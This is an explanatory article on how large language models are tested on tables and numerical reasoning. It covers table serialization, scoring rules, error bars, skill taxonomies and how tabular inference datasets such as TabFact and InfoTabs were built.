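# How large language models are tested on tables and numerical reasoning

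## How a table reaches a language model and how a test is scored

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece (a token) at a time. People increasingly give these models tables from financial reports, survey results, spreadsheets and databases. To test how well a model handles them, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a reference answer for each. They run the model on every question and count how many of its answers agree with the reference. Some questions only require finding the right cell, while others require numerical reasoning because the model has to calculate an answer that isn't in any cell.

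Take an invented company with two sales regions. In Markdown, a plain-text notation that separates columns with vertical bars, its revenue table looks like this:

```
| Region | 2024 | 2025 |
|--------|------|------|
| North  | 120  | 150  |
| South  | 80   | 72   |
| Total  | 200  | 222  |
```

### From a grid to a line of text

A person sees this table as a grid and easily matches the 72 to its headers (the labels that name a column or a row), 2025 and South. The model receives one long string of characters, in which a line break is just another character. Writing a table as such a string is called serialization. Markdown is one format for this. Others include CSV, which puts commas between cells, HTML, which wraps each cell in tags, and JSON, which can repeat the column name beside every value. The choice of format can change a model's accuracy.

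In the Markdown string, "South" comes shortly before 72, but "2025" is three lines further up, and nothing next to the 72 marks it as a 2025 figure. The model has to infer the year from cell order, since 72 is the third cell of its row and 2025 is the third cell of the header row. This is easy with three columns, but with sixty the model has to keep count of many more cells.

Some evidence suggests that models do something like counting. *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes an analysis in which models located a cell by counting delimiters, the marks between cells. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model tracks its position in a text, reports internal representations of row and column number in Markdown tables. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues,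 2026) examines attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its input. Early layers spread attention over the whole table, and middle layers narrowed it to the relevant cells. Blocking attention to the table in either the first or the second quarter of the layers cut accuracy by 44 to 65 points.

When the count goes wrong, the errors follow a pattern. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, gave three small models tables of 256 random values. Each question identified a row by its value in one column and asked for its value in another. On tables with 4 rows and 64 columns, written row by row, one of the models (Qwen Coder 3B) returned a value from the correct row in 69% of cases but from the correct column in only 4%. Picking cells at random would give 25% and 1.6%. The model was much better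 at finding the row, whose values are next to each other in the string, than the column, whose values are spread across it. These models are tiny by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages should not be applied to leading models, but any model that reads a table in this form has to match values to their columns in the same way.

Many real tables are harder to flatten than this. A hierarchical table has headers with several levels or merged cells, so one cell depends on more than one header above or beside it. If the invented company split each year into online and shop sales, "2025" would stretch over two columns, and a reader would need South, 2025 and online to place a single number. *HiTab* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 3,597 mostly hierarchical tables, gives an example from a US National Science Foundation report on graduate students. A reader needs two column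 headers, "Master's" and "Percent", and two row headers, "All full-time" and "Self-support", to find the figure 66.6.

Such nesting often exists only in the layout. *Cost-Effective Numerical QA over Semi-Structured Table* (2026) lists indentation and merged cells as the usual cues, for example when "Year Ended May 31" sits beneath a merged cell reading "2016". Plain Markdown has no merged cells, so whoever converts a table to Markdown must repeat the upper header, drop it, or combine it with the lower one. The method in *QUIETT* (2026) combines two stacked headers into the single column name "eastern ontario / french-language workers".

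Totals can also cause errors. Adding up every row of the 2025 column in the revenue table gives 444, twice the true figure, because one of the rows is itself the total. That row is labeled "Total", but in the graduate-student table, as Cheng and colleagues point out, some rows are sums and aren't labeled as such. The "Federal" row, for example, is the sum of the departments listed under it.

### Tasks and ways of answering

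In table question answering, the model gets a table and a question, such as "How much revenue did South have in 2025?", and should return 72. In tabular natural language inference, it gets the table and a sentence, called the hypothesis, and decides whether the table supports it. The table supports "North's revenue grew by 25%", for example, because revenue rose by 30 from 120. In table-to-text generation, the model describes cells, for instance "South's revenue fell from 80 to 72". In data analysis, it gets a whole file and a request, such as a chart of each region's growth, and writes and runs a program to fulfill it.

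These tasks overlap. Zhou and colleagues note that any statement to be checked can be rewritten as a question, and Cheng and colleagues made their questions from sentences that analysts had already published. For example, they turned a remark that one share was "10 points higher" than another into a question about the difference, with a spreadsheet formula that subtracts one cell from another as the answer. Some benchmarks mix the tasks on purpose. *TableBench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides 886 questions into four categories: fact checking, numerical reasoning, data analysis and visualization.

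A model can also reach its answer in different ways. Suppose it has to calculate the percentage growth in total revenue. If it answers directly, it writes only "11%". With chain-of-thought reasoning, it first writes out the steps, 222 − 200 = 22 and 22 / 200 = 0.11. In code-assisted answering, it writes a short program or database query, and a separate interpreter does the arithmetic. Wu and colleagues also tested a hybrid in which the model writes Python-like steps but works out the results itself.

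A small change to the prompt can switch a model from direct answers to written reasoning. The two prompts for table questions in *TableMaster* (2025) are nearly identical, except that one calls for an answer "directly" and the other "step by step". How much written reasoning helps evidently depends on the questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) tested two small models on "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about simple tables. Llama 3.1 8B went from 42% correct with direct answers to 86% with written reasoning, and Qwen 2.5 7B went from 52% to 97%. But on 2,000 questions from four other table datasets, Wang and colleagues measured a gain of only about five points for the same two models (57.0% to 62.4% and 62.2% to 67.2%).

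Letting a model run code can also change its score. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the authors' own company, has 27 questions about the records of a simulated business. GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, answered 8 correctly without code and 24 with it, with one attempt per question. One question required matching 250 customer accounts with 3,000 support tickets, which a script can do almost instantly but a model does badly when it has to read through pages of records. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports only modest gains from code on 436 calculation problems, all of which took fewer than 40 lines of Python. The most likely reason for the difference is the amount of data, more than the difficulty of the calculations.

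Tests also differ in what help the model has had beforehand. In zero-shot prompting, the model gets only the instruction, the table and the question. In few-shot prompting, the prompt also contains some solved examples, each with its own table, question and answer. Fine-tuning trains the model further on such examples, and Wu and colleagues assembled almost 20,000 for this purpose. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, Table-R1-7B, a Qwen-family model with extra training on table tasks, reached 82.3% with written reasoning, against 67.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B. According to Zhou and colleagues, however, fine-tuned models tend to get worse on kinds of data outside their training. Two published scores on one benchmark are therefore comparable only if the prompting, the training and the permitted tools were alike.

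### Turning answers into a score

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. It means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy that guessing would give. The chance level is 50% for a balanced set of true-or-false statements, so a score of 55% is little better than guessing. It is nominally 25% for questions with four options, but guessing can score higher if some letters are correct more often than others. On the 200 four-option questions of *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, a program that always picked the most frequent correct letter would score 31.5%. Models that answered directly, without tools, scored between 27% and 42%, so some did worse than that program. Blind guessing almost never works on open questions, but a model that returned a random number from the revenue table would still be right one time in six on simple lookups.

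The strictest rule for deciding whether an answer is correct is exact match, which requires the answer to equal the reference character for character. This works for a short answer like "72", but it rejects "72.0", and it rejects "0.11" when the reference is "11%". Zhou and colleagues give the example of "Jan 1" and "01-01", which exact match also treats as different. Researchers usually address this by converting both the answer and the reference to a standard form before comparing them, but research groups use different conversion rules, so their scores don't measure quite the same thing.

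Exact match doesn't work well for whole sentences, since there are many good ways to describe the same cells. Researchers have long used text-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE instead, which are higher when an answer shares more words with a reference text. *TableBench* uses ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the reference is "South's revenue fell from 80 to 72" and a model writes "South's revenue rose from 80 to 72". Six of the seven words match in order, so the score is 6/7, or about 0.86, even though the answer gets the direction of the change wrong. "Sales there dropped by 10%" is true but scores zero because it shares no words with the reference. A second language model can judge the answer instead, but it can make mistakes, as can the people who write reference answers.

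### Sampling error

Even with perfect grading, a benchmark holds only some of the questions it could have held, and another selection would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of that share is

√( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* ).

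A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, or about 72% to 88%. On 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the interval runs from 77.5% to 82.5%. Ten times as many questions make the interval only about three times narrower, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

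The formula is an approximation and gets worse as tests get smaller. A model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly has, by this formula, an error of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests for which they knew the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that behaves better near 0% and 100%. For a score of 80% the choice makes little difference:

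| Questions | Standard error | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 72.2% to 87.8% | 71.1% to 86.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 77.5% to 82.5% | 77.4% to 82.4% |

A more serious problem is that table benchmarks often ask several questions about the same table. If a model misreads the header, it may get all of them wrong. In the extreme case, where the ten questions on each of 100 tables always succeed or fail as a block, the 1,000 questions carry no more information than 100, and the standard error is back at 4 points. Miller found an effect almost this large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, where the standard error was three times as large once he allowed for the grouping.

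### An average and a single answer

All of this concerns how precisely a test measures a model's average accuracy, but someone who asks for one figure from one table wants to know how likely that answer is to be right. The two can easily differ. If a fifth of a test's questions ask for percentages and the rest are lookups, a model that gets each kind right 80% of the time would score 80%, and so would a model that gets every lookup right and every percentage wrong.

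*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, compares "Penguins in a Table" with a set of logic questions. The tested models averaged about 83% on both. On the table problems, results varied less when a question was repeated and more from one question to another, so a user's chance of a right answer there depends more on the question. NIST also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the test's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Sampling error accounts for the uncertainty in generalizing from the first to the second only if the user's tables resemble those in the test.

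The wording of questions also matters. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, rephrased benchmark questions without changing their meaning. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, two versions of Llama had average success rates within 0.1 points of each other. The older version was 10 points ahead when a model had to get all five wordings of a question right, but 9.3 points behind when one was enough. The averages show only that the two models are about equally likely to answer a random question in a random wording correctly. The older model is better for someone who needs the right answer however they phrase the question, and the newer one is better for someone who can try several phrasings and recognise a right answer.

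## Numerical reasoning divided into skills

A researcher has to sort test questions by the skills they need to find out whether a model's errors are concentrated in, for instance, percentages or very long numbers. For tables, *Exploring the Numerical Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Akhtar, Shankarampeta et al., 2023) sorts these skills into four levels. Representation is about the form in which a text gives a number, and number sense is about how large the number is and what it means in context. Manipulation covers basic operations on numbers, and complex reasoning covers word problems that take several steps.

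### The four levels

The examples below use the invented company's revenue table, with figures in millions of dollars. North's revenue rose from 120 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, South's fell from 80 to 72, and the total rose from 200 to 222.

| Level | Skill | What it involves | A statement the table supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Numeration | Matching words to digits | South earned seventy-two million dollars in 2025. |
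| Representation | Heterogeneous number types | Reading dates, prices, percentages, ordinals and scientific notation | North earned $1.5 × 10⁸ in 2025. |
| Representation | Negative numbers | Reading a minus sign | South's revenue changed by −8 million dollars. |
| Number sense | Scale | Relating a number to its unit | South earned 7.2 billion cents in 2025. |
| Number sense | Comparison | Telling which number is larger | North earned more than South in 2025. |
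| Number sense | Range | Telling whether a number lies within limits | South earned between $70 million and $80 million in 2025. |
| Number sense | Approximation | Accepting a rounded value | Total revenue in 2025 was about $220 million. |
| Manipulation | Sorting | Putting values in order | South's 2025 revenue was the lowest of the four regional figures. |
| Manipulation | Simple arithmetic | Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing | Total revenue rose by $22 million. |
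| Complex reasoning | Numerical word problems | Combining several steps | If both regions repeat their 2025 change in 2026, total revenue will be $244 million. |

Some of these skills are broader than their names suggest. To read negative numbers, a model has to distinguish the minus sign in −2 from the same mark in the subtraction "1-3", in the date "12-12-2022", and in a range from one to three. The scale skill includes everyday knowledge about measurements, such as whether a car going at 80 km/h is within the speed limit. Word problems can also require facts that are not in the table.

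Most real sentences need more than one skill. The −8 in the example isn't in the revenue table, so a model has to subtract before it can check the sign. Checking the statement about a range takes two comparisons, and sorting takes many.

Akhtar and colleagues count eleven types of reasoning but define only these ten. The eleventh appears to be a set of "counterfactual" tables, in which they swapped cells to make a true sentence false or a false one true. These tables test whether a model reads the data it is given, which is important but isn't a numerical skill.

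### Children's learning and an earlier scheme

The taxonomy draws partly on research into how children learn about numbers. Akhtar and colleagues cite findings that children start sorting objects by the age of two, recite numbers in order between two and three, and have some mental model of negative numbers by first grade, at about six. They note that adults usually remember the results of simple sums, while children work them out.

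These ages don't follow the order of the levels. Toddlers can sort, but sorting is at the third level, while negative numbers, which children meet years later, are at the first. The comparison is loose, because two-year-olds sort toys rather than box-office figures, but it means the levels can't be read as stages of child development. They are based on a judgment about what each task requires.

The other main source is earlier work on numbers in language processing. *Representing Numbers in NLP* (Thawani, Pujara and colleagues, 2021) classifies seven tasks by whether they need an exact or an approximate number, and by whether the number is abstract or grounded, meaning attached to something in the world. Subtracting 200 from 222 is exact and abstract, while judging whether $222 million is a plausible revenue for a corner shop is approximate and grounded. The scheme draws on a cognitive science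 theory about the core systems people use to represent number.

According to *NUMCoT* (2024), a study of numerals and units, the seven tasks are simple arithmetic, numeration, comparison of magnitudes, word problems, exact facts, estimation of measurements, and prediction of numbers in text. The study also lists tasks that the grid leaves out, such as matching different written forms of a number ("twelve" and "12") and deciding whether one statement about a quantity follows from another. Akhtar and colleagues call the first of these numeration and use the second as the format for all their tests.

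The grid doesn't rank tasks by difficulty, so it implies nothing about which tasks depend on others. But it separates two kinds of failure that the four levels mix together. A model may subtract correctly but fail to recognize a plausible revenue, and in the four-level taxonomy that failure could appear under scale, approximation or word problems.

### What the hierarchy claims

Calling the taxonomy a hierarchy implies that higher skills depend on lower ones. Akhtar and colleagues state that manipulating numbers requires understanding how they are represented and what they mean, and that complex reasoning builds on all the earlier levels.

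This can't be true of every pair of skills, because nobody needs to read dates to subtract 200 from 222. It is more defensible to claim that a task requires only the lower skills used in its own steps. For example, ranking the four regional figures requires comparing them. If a model reliably ranked 72, 80, 120 and 150 but couldn't correctly compare 80 with 72, that would be evidence against the hierarchy. The two questions would have to use the same numbers and similar wording, or some other difference between them might explain the result.

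A 2024 study, *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, used pairs of questions like these, with an easier and a harder version in each pair. Its consistency score is the probability that a model solves the easier problem if it has solved the harder one. GPT-4 had the highest score, 92.2%, which means it failed about one in thirteen of the easier problems whose harder versions it could solve. Some of these failures may be random slips. A failure counts against the hierarchy only if it recurs when the question is repeated.

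Akhtar and colleagues report that models did relatively well on word problems but struggled with numeration and comparison. This looks like stronger counter-evidence, but the questions for different skills also differed in their tables and wording. The 238 word-problem items came from a set of school-style mathematics problems, while most of the 166,319 numeration items must have come from a much larger set of general tables, which supplied about three quarters of all the test items.

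*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested recent models on both isolated number tasks and word problems. Gemini 3, with its reasoning set to the minimum, got 92.5% of the isolated tasks right at ordinary number lengths, against 76.6% for GPT-5.4. On the word problems, GPT-5.4 scored 96.8% and Gemini 26.4%. GPT-5.4 was thus worse at the basic skills and far better at the complex ones, but the isolated tasks include operations on single digits and on scientific notation that school word problems rarely need. Something besides difficulty probably also affected the word-problem scores, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7% on the original problems and 85.5% on versions with an added clause, which should be harder.

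It is also possible to look for a hierarchy in the order in which models learn. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through training on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones, most of them about words and text. A typical composite task was to turn "run" into "running" and then into capitals. If *t* is the first point in training at which accuracy on a task passes a fixed threshold, the hierarchy predicts that

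*t*(simple task) ≤ *t*(composite task)

for every simple task that a composite one contains. Composite tasks did most often come after their components, which makes the order a strong tendency but not a law. It doesn't prove dependence either. A model that gets each of two steps right 90% of the time, with independent errors, completes both only 81% of the time, so a composite task would tend to reach the threshold later in any case. Liu and colleagues themselves caution that the dependencies describe how they built the tasks, not what happens inside a model.

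High scores on all the lower-level skills don't guarantee a high score on word problems, even if word problems require those skills. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports that models which had mastered two skills separately, and could apply them accurately one after the other, often couldn't apply both in a single call. In a record-editing task, their outputs kept the earlier of two edits 60% to 72% of the time but the later one only 10% to 30%.

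### "About two hours" and "about 150 minutes"

Approximation is the skill for which the right answer is hardest to decide. A table in Akhtar and colleagues' paper gives the running time of the film *Hulk* as 138 minutes. They label the sentence "The movie can be watched in about two hours" as entailed by the table and "The movie has a length of about 150 minutes" as contradicted, even though 138 minutes is closer to 150 minutes than to two hours.

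No rule based on distance alone can produce both labels, because any tolerance wide enough for two hours also lets in 150 minutes. Rounding works only if the two sentences are rounded differently:

| Rule | "About two hours" | "About 150 minutes" |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5% of 138 | False | False |
| Within 10% of 138 | False | True |
| Within 15% of 138 | True | True |
| 138 rounded to the nearest ten minutes | False | False |
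| 138 rounded to the nearest half-hour | False | True |
| Hours rounded to whole hours, minutes to tens | True | False |
| The paper's labels | True | False |

The rule that fits is that the choice of unit shows how precisely someone is rounding. Someone who gives a duration in hours has rounded to the hour, while someone who gives it in minutes has rounded more finely and should have said "about 140". This agrees with how Akhtar and colleagues made their approximation items, where they rounded smaller numbers to tens.

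Another reading is also sensible, though. Many people would hear "150 minutes" as two and a half hours, and the statement is correct to the nearest half-hour. The practical sense of the first sentence even supports this reading, because a viewer with 150 minutes would see the whole film, while one with exactly two hours would miss the last 18 minutes.

Linguists, who have studied this kind of looseness for decades, call the range of values that a listener will accept for a number its pragmatic halo. *TabVer* (2024), which presents a method for checking claims against tables, notes that multiples of five and ten usually have a larger halo than other numbers, which favors accepting 150. The halo also depends on the setting. If the true figure is 101, a claim of 100 may pass in conversation but not in a scientific article. Similarly, according to *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020), the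 effect of "around" depends on what is being measured. "Around 18 kilometers" is a natural way to round off a bicycle ride, since distances come in fractions of a kilometer. For things that come only in whole numbers, 18 isn't round, so "around 18" suggests that the speaker doesn't know the exact count. *Explaining vague language* (2024) treats the truth conditions of "around" as open, so the word sets no fixed tolerance.

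The most likely explanation for the two labels is that nobody applied a single rule to both sentences. "About two hours" comes from an original sentence in the paper's example, and "about 150 minutes" comes from an altered version of another. A model that consistently accepted anything within 10% would get both items wrong.

Models may also interpret numbers differently from people. People tend to take "$51" as exact and "$50" as approximate. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) compared how models and people read such prices, and found a large opposite effect in at least one model, which favored exact readings for round numbers. An error on an approximation item can therefore come from the arithmetic, from the model's reading of "about", or from the label. *Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task* (Mahendra, Spina and colleagues,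 2025) avoided part of the problem in its items on different ways of writing a number. It left out sentences containing estimates, because changing the number in such a sentence doesn't always make it false.

### Unit conversion

Akhtar and colleagues place unit conversion under scale, at the second level. One of their examples converts Rafael Nadal's height from 1.85 meters to 185 centimeters. This requires multiplying by 100, and multiplication belongs to the third level, so here a lower-level skill seems to depend on a higher-level one.

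A model could convert between metric units just by moving the decimal point, but this doesn't work for feet. Another item gives Nadal's height as 5.2 feet, and to reject it a model has to know roughly how long a foot is and then divide (1.85 m / 0.3048 m per foot is about 6.07 feet). Conversion is better understood as two skills, knowing how the units relate and doing the calculation. A test could separate them by asking the same question with and without the conversion factor in the prompt. If the errors disappear when the factor is included, the model could do the arithmetic but didn't know the factor.

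Mahendra and colleagues classify conversion differently again. Their three skills are arithmetic, comparison and normalization, and normalization includes both writing "sixteen" as "16" and converting 40 mm to 4 cm. Unit conversions stay within the metric system (none go from kilometers to miles, for example), so the arithmetic is easy. Even so, DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained for this kind of inference, judged 97% of the items on number words correctly but only 89% of those on units. Most of the other models they tested also did worse on units, a difference that a single normalization score would not show.

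### Other ways to divide the field

Suppose a model answers "8%" when asked by what percentage South's revenue fell in 2025. The correct answer is 10%, because revenue fell by 8 from 80. In Akhtar and colleagues' taxonomy, this is an arithmetic error, or a word-problem error if the question is long enough. Researchers using other classifications would look for the cause elsewhere.

*Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides numerical reasoning by operation and number format. It crosses 17 tasks with four formats (integers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation) and keeps the 41 combinations that make sense and aren't too complex. The tasks come from school curricula and fall into arithmetic, comparison, conversion between formats, and digit understanding. Digit understanding, which has no counterpart in the four levels, includes finding the third digit of a number, counting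 its digits, and adding two numbers without carrying, so that 12345 and 34567 give 46802.

Yang and colleagues also varied the length of the numbers, up to 100 digits for easier tasks, so they could distinguish a model that can't add from one that can't add long numbers. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, added integers almost perfectly at the shortest lengths but got only about 15% right at the longest. With fractions and scientific notation, the models averaged below 20% even for numbers of one to four digits. A single score for "simple arithmetic" would hide these differences. But the questions state their numbers outright, so they don't test whether a model can pick the right numbers from a table.

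The model may have got the answer about South wrong because it read the wrong row or year. *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats finding a value as a separate ability. Its benchmark, NumericBench, divides numerical ability into number recognition, arithmetic, contextual retrieval, comparison, summary and logical reasoning. One retrieval task is to find the date on which a share price first reached 61.76 yuan, in records that average more than 27,000 tokens. Summary covers totals, averages and counts, and logical reasoning means continuing a number sequence.

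Akhtar and colleagues' taxonomy has no category for retrieval or counting, although they call it "complete" in the published abstract. For tables, the lack of retrieval is a serious gap, because a model that misreads a column will fail at comparison, sorting and arithmetic. Li and colleagues' categories, however, overlap. One of their comparison questions asks for the lowest closing price among the 45 days with the highest trading value, which also requires retrieval and sorting.

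Ni divides numerical ability into skills according to the presumed source of a model's errors. Representational grounding means connecting a written number to its value, so that 0.5, ½ and 50% count as the same quantity. Procedural grounding means carrying out a calculation correctly, including on numbers longer than those in the model's training data. Ni puts sorting under representational grounding, while Akhtar and colleagues class it as manipulation.

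This division is meant to predict which remedy will work. When Ni let Gemini 3 reason at length, its accuracy on unusually long numbers rose by 29 points on procedural tasks but by only 9 on representational ones. This fits the idea that written steps help more with calculating than with reading numbers. The longer reasoning used about 21 times as many tokens and lowered overall accuracy at ordinary lengths from 92.5% to 86.4%. If extra reasoning corrected the "8%" to 10%, Ni's scheme would suggest a procedural error, although the model might just have reread the question.

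*SenseMath* (2026) gives "number sense" another meaning, dividing it into shortcut use, judgment and generation. A shortcut might be to work out 99 × 5 as 500 − 5. A model could be good at every number-sense skill in Akhtar and colleagues' list without ever using such shortcuts, so the two sources' results for "number sense" aren't comparable.

Mahendra and colleagues divide numerical reasoning into three much coarser skills, but their benchmark includes sentences that the given information neither supports nor contradicts. For example, if Sam has 9 dimes and his father gives him "more", nobody can tell whether he now has 16. The models they tested had particular trouble with such cases, a weakness that Akhtar and colleagues' tests can't detect because every sentence in them is either entailed or contradicted. Their results also show the value of testing skills separately, since models with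 special training in mathematics did better than their general-purpose counterparts only on arithmetic, not on comparison or normalization.

Many benchmarks, including TableBench, divide their questions by task rather than by skill. This helps someone choose a model for a particular job, but the task score is the same whether a wrong figure in a data analysis comes from a misread header, a faulty subtraction or a misunderstood unit. To tell these causes apart, a researcher has to change one thing at a time and see whether the answer changes.

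## Deciding whether a table supports a statement

Controlled changes are easiest to score when only two or three answers are possible, as in tabular natural language inference (tabular NLI), where the model labels the relation between a table (the premise) and a sentence (the hypothesis). To define the labels exactly, consider every situation in which all the entries in the table are correct:

- The table entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in all of these situations.
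- The table contradicts the hypothesis if the hypothesis is false in all of them.
- The pair is neutral if the hypothesis is true in some of them and false in others.

The revenue table entails "South's revenue fell in 2025" and contradicts "South's revenue rose in 2025". "South's revenue fell because a shop closed" is neutral. Some datasets use only the first two labels. Fact-checking datasets often call the three labels "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information".

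Checking a statement differs from answering a question because a statement can make several claims at once and is false if any of them is. For example, *TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of statements about Wikipedia tables, includes the false statement that an election had five candidates, two of them Democrats and three Republicans. A model has to check three counts to be sure of such a statement. Even so, Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that yes-or-no questions tend to be the easiest kind of table question.

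In tabular NLI, a statement's label depends on whether the table supports it, not on whether it is true in the world. The party column of that election table lists two California congressmen, Jerome Waldie and John McFall, as Republicans. Both were Democrats, and another column marks them with a "(d)". The dataset still labels as entailed a statement that three of the five incumbents were Democrats, because the party column lists three.

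### Conventions behind the labels

The definition leaves several things open. Each of these statements about the revenue table gets a different label under a different convention:

| Statement | Label under one convention | Label under another |
|---|---|---|
| The company had no revenue in 2023. | Entailed, if anything missing from the table is false | Neutral, if anything missing is unknown |
| North earned two thirds of all revenue in 2025. | Contradicted, if fractions must be exact (the share is 67.6%) | Entailed, if rounding is allowed |
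| North earned $100 million in 2025. | Contradicted, if the number means "exactly" | Entailed, if it means "at least" |
| Total revenue was higher in 2025 than in the year of the most recent Paris Olympics. | Neutral, if only the table counts | Entailed, if the reader may use the fact that they took place in 2024 |

Mahendra and colleagues discuss the "at least" reading for their own data. If Charles traveled for three hours, some people would say that he also traveled for two. The researchers chose to label such pairs of statements as contradictions.

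Datasets differ on whether judging a statement can require knowledge from outside the table. Chen and colleagues accepted only statements that the table alone supports or contradicts, and excluded vague words such as "few". They also dropped the neutral label because their workers often confused it with "refuted". *INFOTABS* (Gupta, Mehta and colleagues, 2020), a dataset about Wikipedia infoboxes (the panels of facts beside an article), keeps the neutral label and allows common knowledge, which almost half of a sample of 160 pairs required. For example, one statement says that someone was "born in summer" when the infobox gives a birthplace in New York and a date in May, which many people would call spring.

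Even careful readers disagree with some labels. The infobox for dressage lists "Individual and team at international levels" under team members. Gupta and colleagues give the label "neutral" to the statement that a dressage athlete can take part in both kinds of event, presumably because the infobox doesn't establish that one person may enter both. When they had five people label each pair of table and statement, the majority agreed with the writer's intended label in only 79% to 84% of cases.

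### How the main datasets were made

TabFact has 118,275 statements about 16,573 tables. Chen and colleagues left out very large or complicated tables and paid online workers to write true statements about the rest. Workers got 45 cents for five simple statements, each about a single row, and 75 cents for five complex ones, which involved several rows and operations such as counting, averaging or finding a maximum. The workers then rewrote true statements to make them false, keeping the length and style, and were not allowed to do this by simply adding "not" or similar words. A final check removed about 18% of the true statements and 27% of the false ones.

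InfoTabs has 23,738 hypotheses about 2,540 infoboxes. For each infobox, workers wrote one sentence that was true, one that was false, and one that might be either. Gupta and colleagues made three test sets of 1,800 infobox-hypothesis pairs each. The first, α1, resembles the training data. For α2, experts changed about two words per sentence to make true sentences false and false ones true. They might change "released in the 21st century" to "released before the 21st century". They left the sentences that might be either unchanged. The third set, α3, covers subjects missing from the training data, such as diseases and festivals.

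*SCITAB* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is much smaller, with 1,225 claims about tables in computer science papers, but its supported claims are sentences that scientists published. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, wrote an opposite version of each claim with as few edits as possible. It also wrote new claims about the tables, and annotators kept those that the tables could neither support nor refute. In an analysis of 100 claims, checking a claim took 4.8 steps on average and at most 11. In a sample of 60 refuted claims, a third were false because of a wrong approximation word, so the uncertainty over "about" affects this dataset too.

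### Turning questions into statements

Researchers can also make hypotheses from existing question-answer pairs, such as the question "By what percentage did South's revenue fall from 2024 to 2025?" and its answer, 10%.

1. Rewrite the question as a sentence with a gap: "South's revenue fell by ___ from 2024 to 2025."
2. Insert the correct answer, 10%, to get an entailed hypothesis.
3. Insert a wrong answer, such as 8%, to get a contradicted one.
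4. For a neutral pair, keep the sentence with 10% but delete the 2024 column from the table.

Akhtar and colleagues used rules to convert TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial reports, into 4,947 hypotheses about 2,156 tables. They chose it because its makers had recorded which cells and which operation produced each answer. Ordinary tabular NLI datasets lack this information, so researchers can't automatically pick out the statements that require, say, subtraction.

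The choice of wrong answer determines what the contradicted version tests. A wrong answer of 8% catches a model that subtracts but forgets to divide. A model can reject 4,000% without looking at the table, because revenue can't fall by more than 100%. Akhtar and colleagues used wrong results close to the right ones for their arithmetic items, such as a profit of $120.9 million for *Hulk* instead of $108.4 million. Mahendra and colleagues allowed any positive number as the wrong result.

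Converting the question into a statement also makes the task easier, because the model only has to decide whether a proposed figure is right instead of producing the answer, 10%, itself.

### Basic numeracy as an inference task

Mahendra and colleagues applied this method to school-style word problems. The story became the premise, and ChatGPT combined the question and its answer into a hypothesis, which the researchers checked. For neutral pairs, they used problems with necessary information removed. The main set also includes items on comparing numbers and on different ways of writing them, for a total of 18,243 pairs. The premises are sentences, so the models didn't have to find anything in a table.

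One study tested 49 open models, from small ones trained specifically for natural language inference to language models with up to 12 billion parameters. The prompts for the larger models included no solved examples and didn't ask for written reasoning. On arithmetic, Google's Gemma 2 9B had the best balance across the three labels and got 65.1% right. DeBERTa-v3, the best of the small models, got 45.1%. Since 42.3% of the arithmetic pairs are entailments, always answering "entailment" would score almost as well as DeBERTa-v3.

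Accuracy can hide this kind of behavior, so many studies of inference report macro-F1 instead. For each label, precision *P* is the share of the model's uses of the label that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of items with that label that the model identifies. The label's F1 is

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

and macro-F1 is the average over all labels. The program that always answered "entailment" would have a macro-F1 of only 0.20, because its F1 is zero for the other two labels. Llemma 7B, a model trained on mathematics, had an accuracy of 42.0% and a macro-F1 of 0.27, so it did little better than that program.

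The models ranked differently on sentences with "more than" or "less than". DeBERTa-v3 got 68.9% of these right, compared with 63.2% for Gemma. Two of the mathematics models identified none of the 2,452 neutral pairs in this part.

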